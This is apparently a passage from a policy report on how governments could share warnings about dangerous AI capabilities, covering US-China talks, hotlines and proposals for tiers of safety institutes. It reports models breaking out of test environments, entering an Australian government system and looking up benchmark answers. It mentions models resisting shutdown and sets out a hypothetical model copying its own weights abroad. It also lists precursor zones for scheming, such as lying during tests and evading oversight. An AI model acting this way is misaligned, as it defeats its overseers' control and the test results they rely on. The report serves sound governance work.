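The order in which these treaties have states share information would also work for AI warnings. A government could report a dangerous capability immediately and add details as testers confirm them. It could mark sensitive details as confidential without holding back the first notice. An international body could then relay that notice to every country at risk, including those outside the agreement. The Network of AI institutes could do this, but it would need staff on call and its members' permission to contact non-members such as Brazil.

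The health test would need more work. The table applies the test's four questions to Omicron, as officials understood it on 24 November 2021, and to the Californian company's model.

| Question | Omicron | The hospital-hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Not yet known | Yes, if attackers can get past its safeguards |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes, until other models can do the same |
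| Risk of international spread? | Yes | Yes, because attackers can use it across borders |
| Risk of restrictions? | Yes | Possibly, after the US ban of June 2026 |

Both meet the criteria, with at least two clear answers. But most powerful new models could cause serious harm across borders, so a strict reading of the criteria would require a warning for nearly every major release. An AI version would need examples or test scores to separate important advances from small ones. These would go out of date quickly, so the agreement would have to let technical experts revise them without renegotiating the whole text. Some people want common international rules on AI incident reporting, but those would not replace the criteria, because they would cover events that have already happened.

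The power to follow up unofficial reports would be more valuable for AI than for nuclear accidents, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about dangerous AI capabilities. When news of Mythos Preview leaked in March 2026, an international body with this power could have asked the US government to confirm the story within a day, rather than leaving other governments to wait for Anthropic's announcement.

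However, the US government can confirm only what it knows. Both treaties place the duty on states, which can normally inspect a reactor or a hospital, but CAISI depends on companies to bring it their models. A treaty that required the United States to warn Brazil would achieve little if companies could lawfully withhold the information from the US government. Countries would first need domestic laws that make developers report dangerous capabilities before release. Countries would probably also exempt models built for their armed forces and intelligence agencies, much as they left nuclear weapons out of the 1986 treaty. Voluntary promises could partly fill that gap, though Russia's response in 2019 suggests that other countries should not rely on them.

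The agreement should also protect those who give warnings. Anthropic had not volunteered the finding that led to the June 2026 ban on two of its models, but other companies could conclude from the ban that it is safer to withhold such findings from officials.

If a government restricts a model because of a warning, an AI agreement could require that government to publish its reasons, check whether other models have the same ability, and set an early date to review the restriction. Some restrictions would still be right, because a company should not be able to shield a dangerous model by reporting it. But these requirements would make it harder to punish one developer for revealing a danger that its competitors' models also pose.

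## China and the exclusion of rival states

The United States and China both belong to the 1986 nuclear convention, so each would have to warn the other about dangerous fallout. They have no similar duty to warn each other about AI, and China does not belong to the Network.

China attended the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and signed the summit's declaration. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the declaration's statement that many AI risks "are best addressed through international cooperation". (MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.) But China did not sign the Seoul statement that led to the Network. An invitation to join looks unlikely while CAISI describes countering "authoritarian influence" as one of its aims in the Network.

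China has since set up its own safety bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association dates from June 2025, and its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". According to MIRI, in September 2026 TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, covered reports of models that resist shutdown, hide their abilities during tests or break out of containment. AISI studies the same problems, so Chinese officials would understand a warning about them. Neither Chinese body is publicly known to exchange test results with the American or British institute.

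### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the Americans treated it as a specialised meeting about managing risk, while China saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

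In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. But after meeting in Geneva, the two governments held no more official AI talks for over two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI and trade with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Because the same two men handle tariffs, a trade dispute could easily interrupt the talks on AI.

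The state visit produced an agreement to set up what the White House calls "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes China's version of the sentence, which uses "AI" instead.

Neither government has published much about how the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again two days later in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent's main AI news from that meeting was an agreement that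 humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The article mentions no progress on the channel. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Even a working channel might not carry a capability warning, because the agreement covers only incidents. When the Californian company in the Brazilian example finds that its unreleased model can break into hospitals, no incident has occurred, so the agreement would give nobody a reason to call Beijing.

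### The case for leaving China out

The argument for exclusion has three premises:

- A warning shows a rival what is possible and where to look for it.
- A warning exposes weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet.
- The rival may use the warning and send nothing back.

A competitor who knows that something works can better judge which expensive experiments are worth running. Chinese institutions have shown interest in American AI models. At a private meeting in Singapore in spring 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to its model Mythos, and the company refused. The White House was alarmed, and American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which cites The New York Times.

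Sharing warnings about unrepaired weaknesses with China is a particular worry because Chinese law requires companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours, and China's intelligence services can see the reports. A Chinese company could therefore be unable to keep an American warning confidential even if it wanted to.

American officials also doubt that China would share warnings in return. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve its own model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general tasks, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers. If so, withholding dangerous details slowed a competitor.

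### The case for telling China

Supporters of inclusion also rely on three premises:

- The harm crosses borders.
- Chinese developers are only months behind and will meet the same capability themselves.
- A government may mistake an accident for an attack if the other side stays silent.

The gap was still wide in the summer of 2026. American and British testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 with ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which NIST describes as the best open-weight model at hacking as of June. In 41 tasks involving the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). But Irregular's *Assessing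 Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that the gap might be shrinking on some long hacking tasks, and Moonshot's next model did far better than K3 on the company's own hacking test.

Researchers on both sides warn that an accident could be misread. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, warns that rivals who already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two governments still have no shared criteria for which incidents deserve a notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

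### Three kinds of danger

These premises are stronger for some capabilities than for others. The table compares a model that can hack, a model that can help make a biological weapon, and a model that has escaped its operators' control.

| Premise | Hacking | Biological weapons | Escape from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a rival what is possible | Strong for details, weak for the bare fact | Strong for details, weak for the bare fact | Weak, unless a copy of the model is loose |
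| Exposes unrepaired weaknesses | Strong until users install repairs | Strong for years | Mostly the developer's own weaknesses |
| Rival may not reciprocate | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Harm crosses borders | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Chinese developers will meet it too | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Silence may look like an attack | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

Excluding rival states makes the most sense for warnings about hacking. The American and Chinese governments both break into foreign systems, so each would be tempted to use the worked examples in the other's warnings, and each has a reason to hide how good its own models are. An early warning could also sound like a threat, for example if the United States told China that an American model could break into hospital networks.

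Knowing that a model has a dangerous capability is of little use to Chinese spies once the developer is about to announce it. It is more useful to Chinese hospitals, which the United States has some interest in protecting because criminals often route attacks through computers they have already taken over in other countries. China learned what Mythos Preview could do from Anthropic's public announcement, but Anthropic withheld the model itself and most of the unrepaired software flaws the model had found. Telling Beijing about the model's capabilities a few days earlier would have given away very little more.

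The details of a biological capability are even more dangerous to share, because there may be no fix to wait for. A hospital can update its software in a week, but a method for making a virus more dangerous could stay useful to attackers for years. Knowing only that the capability exists, however, gives a large state little it doesn't already have. Tsinghua CISS is worried that small groups or individuals could acquire abilities that once belonged only to advanced state laboratories. China could act on a short warning, for instance by asking companies that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully, or by asking developers to keep certain material out of training data. If an epidemic started in China because nobody had warned the government, it would spread to other countries.

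The case for warning a rival is strongest when a model escapes. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect deliberate spying. If the model had got into a Chinese ministry instead, investigators there would have traced the intrusion to a leading American AI company and might well have suspected the US government. Days of silence from Washington would have looked much worse than a prompt message, even though a message would not have proved that the intrusion was an accident.

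Either country could need to send a warning. Kimi K3 got out of a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Because both countries have this problem, both have a reason to reciprocate.

One serious exception is a model that has copied its own weights to a server abroad, because a full warning would reveal the location of a very valuable file to a rival. The sender could begin by sharing the signs of an intrusion and asking for help shutting it down, but it might eventually need Chinese authorities to seize a server that holds the weights. American officials would then have to choose between letting the model run and handing China a copy.

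### Why a rival may not believe a true warning

The arguments so far assume that China would believe what it was told. The 2026 paper *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines why a competitor might not. It models two competing laboratories, each with a warning system whose results the other cannot see. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

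A laboratory that stops to work on safety risks falling behind its competitor. Both laboratories therefore wait for a higher level of risk than they should before acting, and even a compelling warning fails to make them act together. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the term for a system whose state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. In an invented example, each laboratory would stop to work on safety at a 20% risk of disaster if it had no competitor, but waits for 60% because it has one. An accurate warning of a 40% risk would then not persuade either laboratory to stop.

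The race also makes true warnings look manipulative, because a laboratory can gain by frightening its rival into slowing down. As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose the recipient initially puts the chance of a real danger at 10%. It expects the sender to raise the alarm whenever the danger is real, and half the time when it isn't. After hearing the alarm, the recipient should raise its estimate to about 18%. If it could check the evidence well enough to catch nine out of ten false alarms, an alarm that passed the check should raise the estimate to about 69%.

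The paper also finds that a laboratory can undermine trust in everything the two laboratories share if it shows only its most alarming evidence to make a warning more persuasive. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the recipient is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

The paper is about laboratories, and applying it to states extends it. Unlike a laboratory, a government can use spies to check a claim, has to think about war as well as market position, and may not control the companies whose models it is warning about. Still, the suspicion is easy to find between these two governments. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called warnings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fearmongering to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. When Washington proposed talks, Chinese commentators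 took this as a sign that the Americans feared losing the race (Asia Times (2026)). Bessent summarized the trap in September when he said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The trap matters most when acting on a warning would require the recipient to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of an AI race, predicts that even a limited disaster would not change the race much unless it changed what the competitors stood to gain or lose. But a health ministry can install updates and back up patient records without slowing any laboratory. Even if the warning turned out to be exaggerated, the hospitals would have fixed some old software. Beijing could therefore act on many warnings without being sure they were accurate.

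Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing to use a dangerous military technology. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close drastically cut safety to win. Chinese developers are now close enough to check many American claims within months, so a warning could be both more credible to them and more likely to make them hurry.

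Partial openness can also make restraint less likely. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a model in which faster detection reduces what a company loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, more transparency can therefore break an arrangement in which both companies would have stopped early. The arrangement becomes stable again only when detection is very fast, and occasional messages between Washington and Beijing would be much slower than that.

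### Moonshot's announcement

Warnings can also come from China. On 23 October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and published an account of the model's hacking ability that resembles a capability warning. The company had removed hacking-related data from the model's training material and from the environments where it practised tasks, but kept its general coding skills. Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

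Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a Chinese competitor | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The released model failed twice as many tasks as the untrimmed version, but it still solved well over twice as many as K3. Trimming the model was a real sacrifice for a company competing on test scores, but defenders should still worry about the released version. DeepSeek's score also limits the benefit of trimming, because an attacker could choose a competitor's model.

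Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, so anyone who read the announcement had up to 12 days' notice before attackers could download the model and run it without supervision. This would have been more notice than many hospitals in Recife could expect from an American company that announced a dangerous ability on the day of release. But Moonshot notified everyone at once, and there is no public sign that it told any foreign government earlier.

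The announcement also fits the advice about evidence drawn from the race model. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until it published the weights. After that, CAISI could run the model itself. Chinese testers can't run Mythos 5 themselves, so China would have to trust an American warning about it more than the United States had to trust Moonshot's.

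But if a Chinese company kept a more dangerous model private, Washington would depend on someone choosing to disclose it. The United States would find it harder to ask for such a warning if it had never given China one. Chinese law could also limit what companies share. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. The draft seems unlikely to affect a plain statement like Moonshot's, but it might stop a Chinese company from sending foreign testers the tools behind its results.

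### Sharing methods without results

The two governments could exchange test methods without sharing the results. Bessent expected the talks to include best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list this subject. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

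If Chinese and American testers measured the same thing in the same way, each side could better understand a later warning from the other. Each would also be closer to checking the warning itself, which is the recommendation drawn from the race model. But sharing methods is not enough to warn the other side about a particular model. A Chinese official who knew how CAISI tests for hacking would still not know that a model due next month had passed its test.

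Some methods are also risky to share, such as techniques for drawing out a model's full hacking or biological ability. Tests for whether a model lies to its operators or tries to leave its test environment are safer to share, because they mainly help people control models. Both sides could start with these tests, especially since TC260 already recognises the problems they address.

### Warning only about loss of control

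A second compromise would be to share warnings only about models that act outside their operators' control. The case for excluding rival states is weakest for this danger, and the warnings would leave out most of the information that the two countries' spies want. AI Safety China's *China US launch AI dialogue* reports that an expert at Tsinghua CISS considers a sweeping US–China agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow steps, including a way to communicate about AI incidents.

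The governments would still need to agree on a threshold. If they copied California's and required death or injury, the Hugging Face breach would not have counted. A more useful rule would cover any case where a model enters an outsider's system without its operators' permission and may still be active, or could reasonably look like a foreign attack. It would not cover a test agent that only looks up answers on a public website.

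Officials also have to hear about the escape before they can report it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. If developers in both countries did this, each company could report to its own government, which would then contact the other government, so an American company would not have to decide by itself what to tell Beijing.

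This compromise would not help hospitals threatened by a model that is working as its users intend. If a criminal ordered the Californian company's model to attack Recife, nobody would have lost control of it.

### A crisis hotline

The September agreement is the beginning of a hotline. It could stop a misunderstanding from growing if the person who answers has the authority and technical help to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that, without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, a leaders' agreement produces "a channel rather than a process". The mismatch in Geneva is a reason to take this argument seriously. A Chinese diplomat who receives a message at night about a runaway agent needs an engineer who can find the agent on a Chinese network.

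Officials could prepare by rehearsing a fictional incident together, as the IAEA's members do for nuclear accidents. They could agree in advance on a short first message that covers which systems the model has reached, how to recognise its activity, and whether its operators have stopped it. They should be able to send this message before the company understands the cause. The Chinese and US militaries plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so the governments would need to decide which channel to use when an AI agent enters a military network.

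Even with a good hotline, a government could falsely blame a runaway model for an attack it had ordered itself. The recipient should therefore treat the message as unverified and keep defending the affected systems while checking it. If the sender provides the model's addresses and account names, the recipient can compare them with its own logs.

### A neutral intermediary

Another government or an international body could examine the evidence and tell the rival only its conclusion. This would help keep sensitive details secret and guard against exaggerated warnings. For example, a Singaporean tester could confirm to China that an American model had broken into a hospital system, but not reveal how it did so. The race model suggests that China would find the warning easier to believe after such a check, if it trusted the tester.

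The United Nations is one possible channel for these warnings. It brought 193 member states together in Geneva in summer 2026 for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and has an independent scientific panel on AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026). In its present form, the panel could hardly handle an urgent warning, because its published purpose is to inform that dialogue. Unofficial meetings of scholars and former officials are quicker to arrange, and Tsinghua CISS recommends them as a supplement to official talks. But the request for Mythos in Singapore was made at such a meeting and left the White House more suspicious.

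An intermediary would also need access to unreleased models, strong security and enough skilled staff to repeat the tests. It would become an obvious target for intelligence services. In September 2026 the White House was unwilling to let even AISI test new American models before its own agencies had finished, so it would be unlikely to give them to a tester chosen partly by Beijing. For now, an intermediary could more realistically relay a short notice from one government to the other, or judge evidence from an already released model.

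## Which governments should be warned: the main proposals compared

A developer that finds a dangerous capability could warn only its home government, every country where it sells the model, every affected country, its home government's trusted allies, or all governments at once. The choice matters most when the capability threatens software that people use worldwide. Suppose a Californian company finds that its model has a capability that threatens a Dutch firm's records software, which hospitals use in 60 countries, including the United States and Brazil. The company plans to sell the model in 100 countries, including 50 of those 60.

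Each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. If every government had an independent 1% chance of leaking a warning before the release, telling five governments would carry a risk of about 5%, and telling all 60 about 45%. How much a leak matters depends on what the warning contains, since a worked example would be far more useful to criminals than the bare fact that the capability exists.

### The home government only

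There are good reasons to tell the US government early. A company's home government has the most direct authority over it. In June 2026, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. Telling only one government also keeps the risk of a leak low, and American hospitals have a fair claim on their own government's protection.

The rule guarantees a warning to only one of the 60 countries, the United States, so it works as a first step but is incomplete. The US government has no duty to hospitals in Recife. It could forward the warning, and diplomats probably know better than a software company which foreign officials can keep a secret. But forwarding would be optional, and an American intelligence service might prefer to keep a useful flaw quiet.

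### Every country where the company sells the model

One proposal is that a company should warn the government of each country where it earns money, because it arguably owes safety information to the people there. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way, since most of its duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market. The rule is easy to follow because the company already has a list of its markets. It is also easier to enforce than the other proposals, because a government can threaten to close its market to a company that doesn't share a warning.

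However, an attacker can use the model against a country where nobody sells it. In the example, the company would warn 50 countries that have the hospital software and 50 that don't, and would miss ten that do. The rule also fails when a company withholds a model because it is dangerous. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale anywhere, so it would have had to warn hardly any governments.

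Supporters could extend the duty to every country where the company sells anything. That would cover Mythos Preview, but not countries that the company avoids or ignores. Sales are therefore a poor way to choose which countries need a warning, although they are a good basis for enforcing the duty to warn.

### Every affected country

The 1986 nuclear convention already applies to fallout the rule that people in danger should have the chance to protect themselves, whether or not their government is friendly. For hospital software there is also a practical reason to warn every affected country, because records at a hospital in Recife have to be backed up by someone there, who will not start until a warning arrives.

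Critics can object that nobody knows exactly who is affected. Many Log4j users did not know they had it, and a model that is good at hacking in general threatens almost every country. The rule could then require a warning to all 193 members of the United Nations, including the home government's rivals. Under the same assumption as before, the chance that at least one of them would leak the warning is about 86%.

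The company can begin without a perfect list, because the Dutch firm knows where its customers are. Because the risk of a leak is high, the company should not send 193 governments a worked example, but that risk is a weak reason to withhold the bare fact. If the company sent only the bare fact, this rule would reach all 60 countries while their hospitals still had time to prepare. The details should go first to the Dutch firm, which can repair the software.

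### Trusted allies

Governments normally share secrets with other governments that can protect the information and offer something in return. An ally that meets both conditions can receive the whole file, including test methods and worked examples, then repeat the tests and perhaps find something the first team missed. Most of the 60 governments could not do this, so a rule that treated them all alike would either waste the allies' skills or expose the details.

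But a country that isn't a trusted partner can still have vulnerable hospitals. The Five Eyes alliance includes at most five of the 60 countries, and does not include the Netherlands, where the engineers who must repair the software work. Allies could pass the warning on, but intelligence partners normally need the sender's permission to do that, so the sender would have to give it in advance. The home government would also decide which allies to trust, and could change its mind as quickly as it did in June. The rule makes sense for the details of the attack, but it doesn't justify keeping the bare fact from the other 55 countries.

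### Everyone at once

Publishing a warning treats all governments equally and gives no intelligence service a head start. Nobody has to decide who deserves to know, and no government can stop the warning once it is public. Most governments got their first official word of Mythos Preview from Anthropic's April announcement, which gave them more information than they received through private channels.

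One objection to announcing a dangerous capability is that attackers will also read the announcement. While the company keeps the model on its own servers, they can do little with the news except try to steal access or get more out of weaker models. The objection is much stronger if anyone will soon be able to download the model, and it rules out publishing a working attack before the flaw is fixed.

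A public warning may also be too vague to be useful. The Five Eyes agencies named no product in their June warning, but naming the Dutch firm's software would show criminals where to look. For the hospital software, the AI company could publish a general warning once it had secured the model, and privately tell the 60 governments which product to check.

### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

Of the written proposals, the American plan of June 2024 for coordinated disclosure gives the most detailed procedure. It draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It fills in the three roles of finder, coordinator and defender:

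- The finders may be the developer's own staff, outside testers it has hired, independent researchers or government testers.
- The coordinator, ideally an office that Congress creates, sorts the reports by urgency.
- The defenders include federal agencies, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, and companies that make DNA to order.

A developer reports directly to the coordinator. An independent researcher reports to both the developer and the coordinator, so the developer cannot hide the finding. The coordinator sends each important report to the agency that leads on that kind of danger. For the most serious reports, it also forms a working group of several agencies.

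The plan includes both voluntary and compulsory reporting. The compulsory part relied on President Biden's executive order, which required companies to report certain test results. Without that order, a federal coordinator today would depend mostly on voluntary reports unless Congress required reporting by law.

Those who discover a dangerous capability have several reasons to stay silent. Companies fear that officials will leak their trade secrets. A researcher who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them. When the plan appeared, employees who reported a danger had no specific legal protection, and there was no obvious office to call. The coordinator would therefore need secure channels and clear legal protections as well as technical staff.

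One of the plan's invented scenarios resembles the Brazilian example. Partway through training, a company finds that its model can break into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Agencies and the company then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in American infrastructure. A year later, an American adversary builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

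The scenario begins with a danger to the United States "and other nations" but ends by describing only American infrastructure. An adversary that failed against repaired American hospitals might well attack Brazilian ones next.

The plan's list of possible responses includes passing relevant information to other governments that might be affected. The US could do this through the Five Eyes, through talks with individual countries, or through bodies such as the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. But the plan makes no agency responsible for these warnings and sets no threshold, deadline or minimum content for them. It also leaves reporting systems in Britain and China for others to design.

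The plan's own reasoning supports telling more governments. According to the plan, defenders can stay ahead if attackers either do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. As long as the Californian company keeps its model secure, defenders can therefore stay ahead even if Brazil leaks the news. For every serious report, the coordinator could ask which other countries run the threatened systems and send each of them a one-sentence notice.

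### Zones that lead up to a dangerous capability

A warning could also go out before the dangerous capability exists. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose that developers report "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that the dangerous one requires. They compare a model to a burglar who must be able to hold tools, then use them precisely, then pick locks before robbing a vault. An observer who saw these skills developing could raise the alarm long before the robbery.

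Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They arrange its precursors in zones:

1. The model can reason about itself and can achieve goals.
2. It can reason that others have power over it and that their goals differ from its own.
3. It can reason that it needs to weaken or evade their oversight.
4. It can lie about its abilities or goals during tests.
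5. It can do so under strong oversight.
6. It can cheat on the tests without anyone noticing.

(This simplifies their chart, which lists several skills in most zones.) The last zone is the red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Pistillo and Stix want developers to agree on a set of zones for each danger, because companies currently choose their own thresholds.

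For hacking, the zones might run from reading code, to finding a flaw, to writing a working attack, to taking over a whole network. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. If AISI had treated the first success as a precursor and alerted other governments, those governments could have had up to a year's notice before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But the value of such an alert is easier to see in hindsight. Almost every new model gets better at reading code, and officials who received an alert each time would soon stop paying attention.

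Under the proposal, a developer would report a precursor as soon as it found one in testing, before release. Pistillo and Stix think even two weeks, the EU AI Act's deadline for a notice, is too long. The report would go to an AI safety institute, which does not compete with the company and in most countries cannot fine it. The EU's AI Office can impose fines, so Pistillo and Stix suggest separating the staff who receive reports from those who enforce the law. Another option is leniency for companies that come forward, as in EU cartel cases, where the first company to supply enough evidence escapes a fine.

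The institute would protect the information more strictly as the model moved through the zones, and could eventually classify it as secret. It would also alert other institutes when a model reached a precursor, if those institutes could keep the information secure. Such sharing has some precedent. Pistillo and Stix report that AISI gave its American counterpart its test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the 2024 memorandum.

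Under this design, warnings become more secret as a model gets closer to being able to hack hospitals, so fewer officials are allowed to read them even though more governments need to know. Brazil has no institute in the Network and might not receive even the early alerts.

Pistillo and Stix offer a partial remedy in the "tearline", a practice from American intelligence. A secret report includes a section that officials can share more widely because it gives the report's substance without revealing sources or methods. Pistillo and Stix propose using tearlines between institutes, but the practice would work just as well for a health ministry. AISI could keep the steps of an attack on the Dutch firm's software in the secret part and use one sentence in the shareable section to tell hospitals to check their systems and back up their records. Writing the shareable section for every serious alert,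 before anyone asks for it, would save time when a release is only weeks away.

### Tiers of membership in the Network

Instead of sorting information by danger, Adan and colleagues sort the recipients. Their 2024 proposal for the Network has three tiers:

| Tier | Who would belong | What they would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or equivalent | Everything shared across the Network, and a vote |
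| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning | Selected material and a place in working groups, but no vote |
| Observer | Other countries, international bodies, universities and companies | Selected material for particular projects |

Most of the Network's current members would be in the core tier. Core members would lead working groups and help run the Network, and would need strong cybersecurity because they would see all the shared material. Brazil could join as an associate or an observer, depending on how advanced its AI safety work was.

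The associate tier could also include countries that do substantial AI safety work but are not fully trusted by the core members, mainly China. If the Chinese government's membership proved unacceptable, individual Chinese scientists or research centres could join as observers. They could then take part in selected projects without having access to everything.

Adan and colleagues consider some material safe to share widely, such as how a country set up its institute, which models it thinks need testing, the software for the tests, and definitions of an AI incident. They also see benefits in sharing some test results, since institutes without access to a model could then learn about its risks.

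But they advise against companies giving the whole Network access to unreleased models or other sensitive information for now. A member with weak security might leak the technical details. Companies may also prefer to choose which institutes they deal with, and the Network has no way to make them cooperate. The American and British institutes have more influence because companies have a presence in their countries.

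This advice is sensible for models and technical files, but it means that even a core member such as Japan might have to wait for the United States or Britain to tell it about an unreleased model. The proposal does not cover what should happen when one of these countries finds something alarming.

The tiers also reflect how much a country can contribute to AI safety, which is a poor guide to how much danger its hospitals face. A country with no AI experts would be an observer at best, even if its hospitals used very old computers. The Network could correct this by giving all three tiers the same short notices and reserving the technical material for the core.

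Adan and colleagues also propose a small permanent secretariat, which could send the notices. They expected the US and British institutes to hold its permanent seats, with one to three other core members serving in rotation. That was a natural choice in 2024, but after the American restrictions of 2026, members might want a rule that no single government can hold up a notice.

### The request at the United Nations

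On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked governments for common rules at a UN Security Council meeting on AI that France had convened. Their companies were at the centre of that year's disputes. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and for "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

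He also wanted secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share emerging vulnerabilities and threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That description is broad enough to cover capability warnings. Because it includes operators, a hospital group in Recife might be warned directly instead of waiting for a ministry.

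Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common testing standards and systems that would let states assess the capabilities of frontier models. A government that could make its own assessment would depend less on a company's decision to warn it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

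The companies' requests were welcome but incomplete. ABC News notes that both companies released new models in the week after they called for a slower pace. The companies also didn't need the United Nations to warn more governments. OpenAI could immediately give Brazil's health ministry a contact and promise it early notice. Common rules would still help, because they would bind competitors that made no such promise.

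The United States refused. The day before the meeting, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, and pointed to its lead over China. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He added that the United States wanted its allies to share in the technology's benefits. The next day, Politico reported the White House's request to hold new models back from AISI.

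Kratsios had already said in New Delhi earlier in 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Common Dreams reports. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reports that the United States again argued for a hands-off approach at a G20 technology meeting in early September, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked officials to set up safety tests.

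The American objection is much stronger against a global regulator than against a warning channel, because a regulator could delay a release or impose its members' political views on a company. A warning channel needs only a list of contacts and an agreed form for a short message, which give it no such power. The Trump administration seems to accept this distinction when it suits its interests, since in the same month it agreed to set up a channel with China for AI incidents.

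China also had reservations. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against dividing countries into technological cliques and promoted open-source models. Open models can help poorer countries run their own tests, but developers cannot withdraw them after a warning.

### Other proposals for a shared channel

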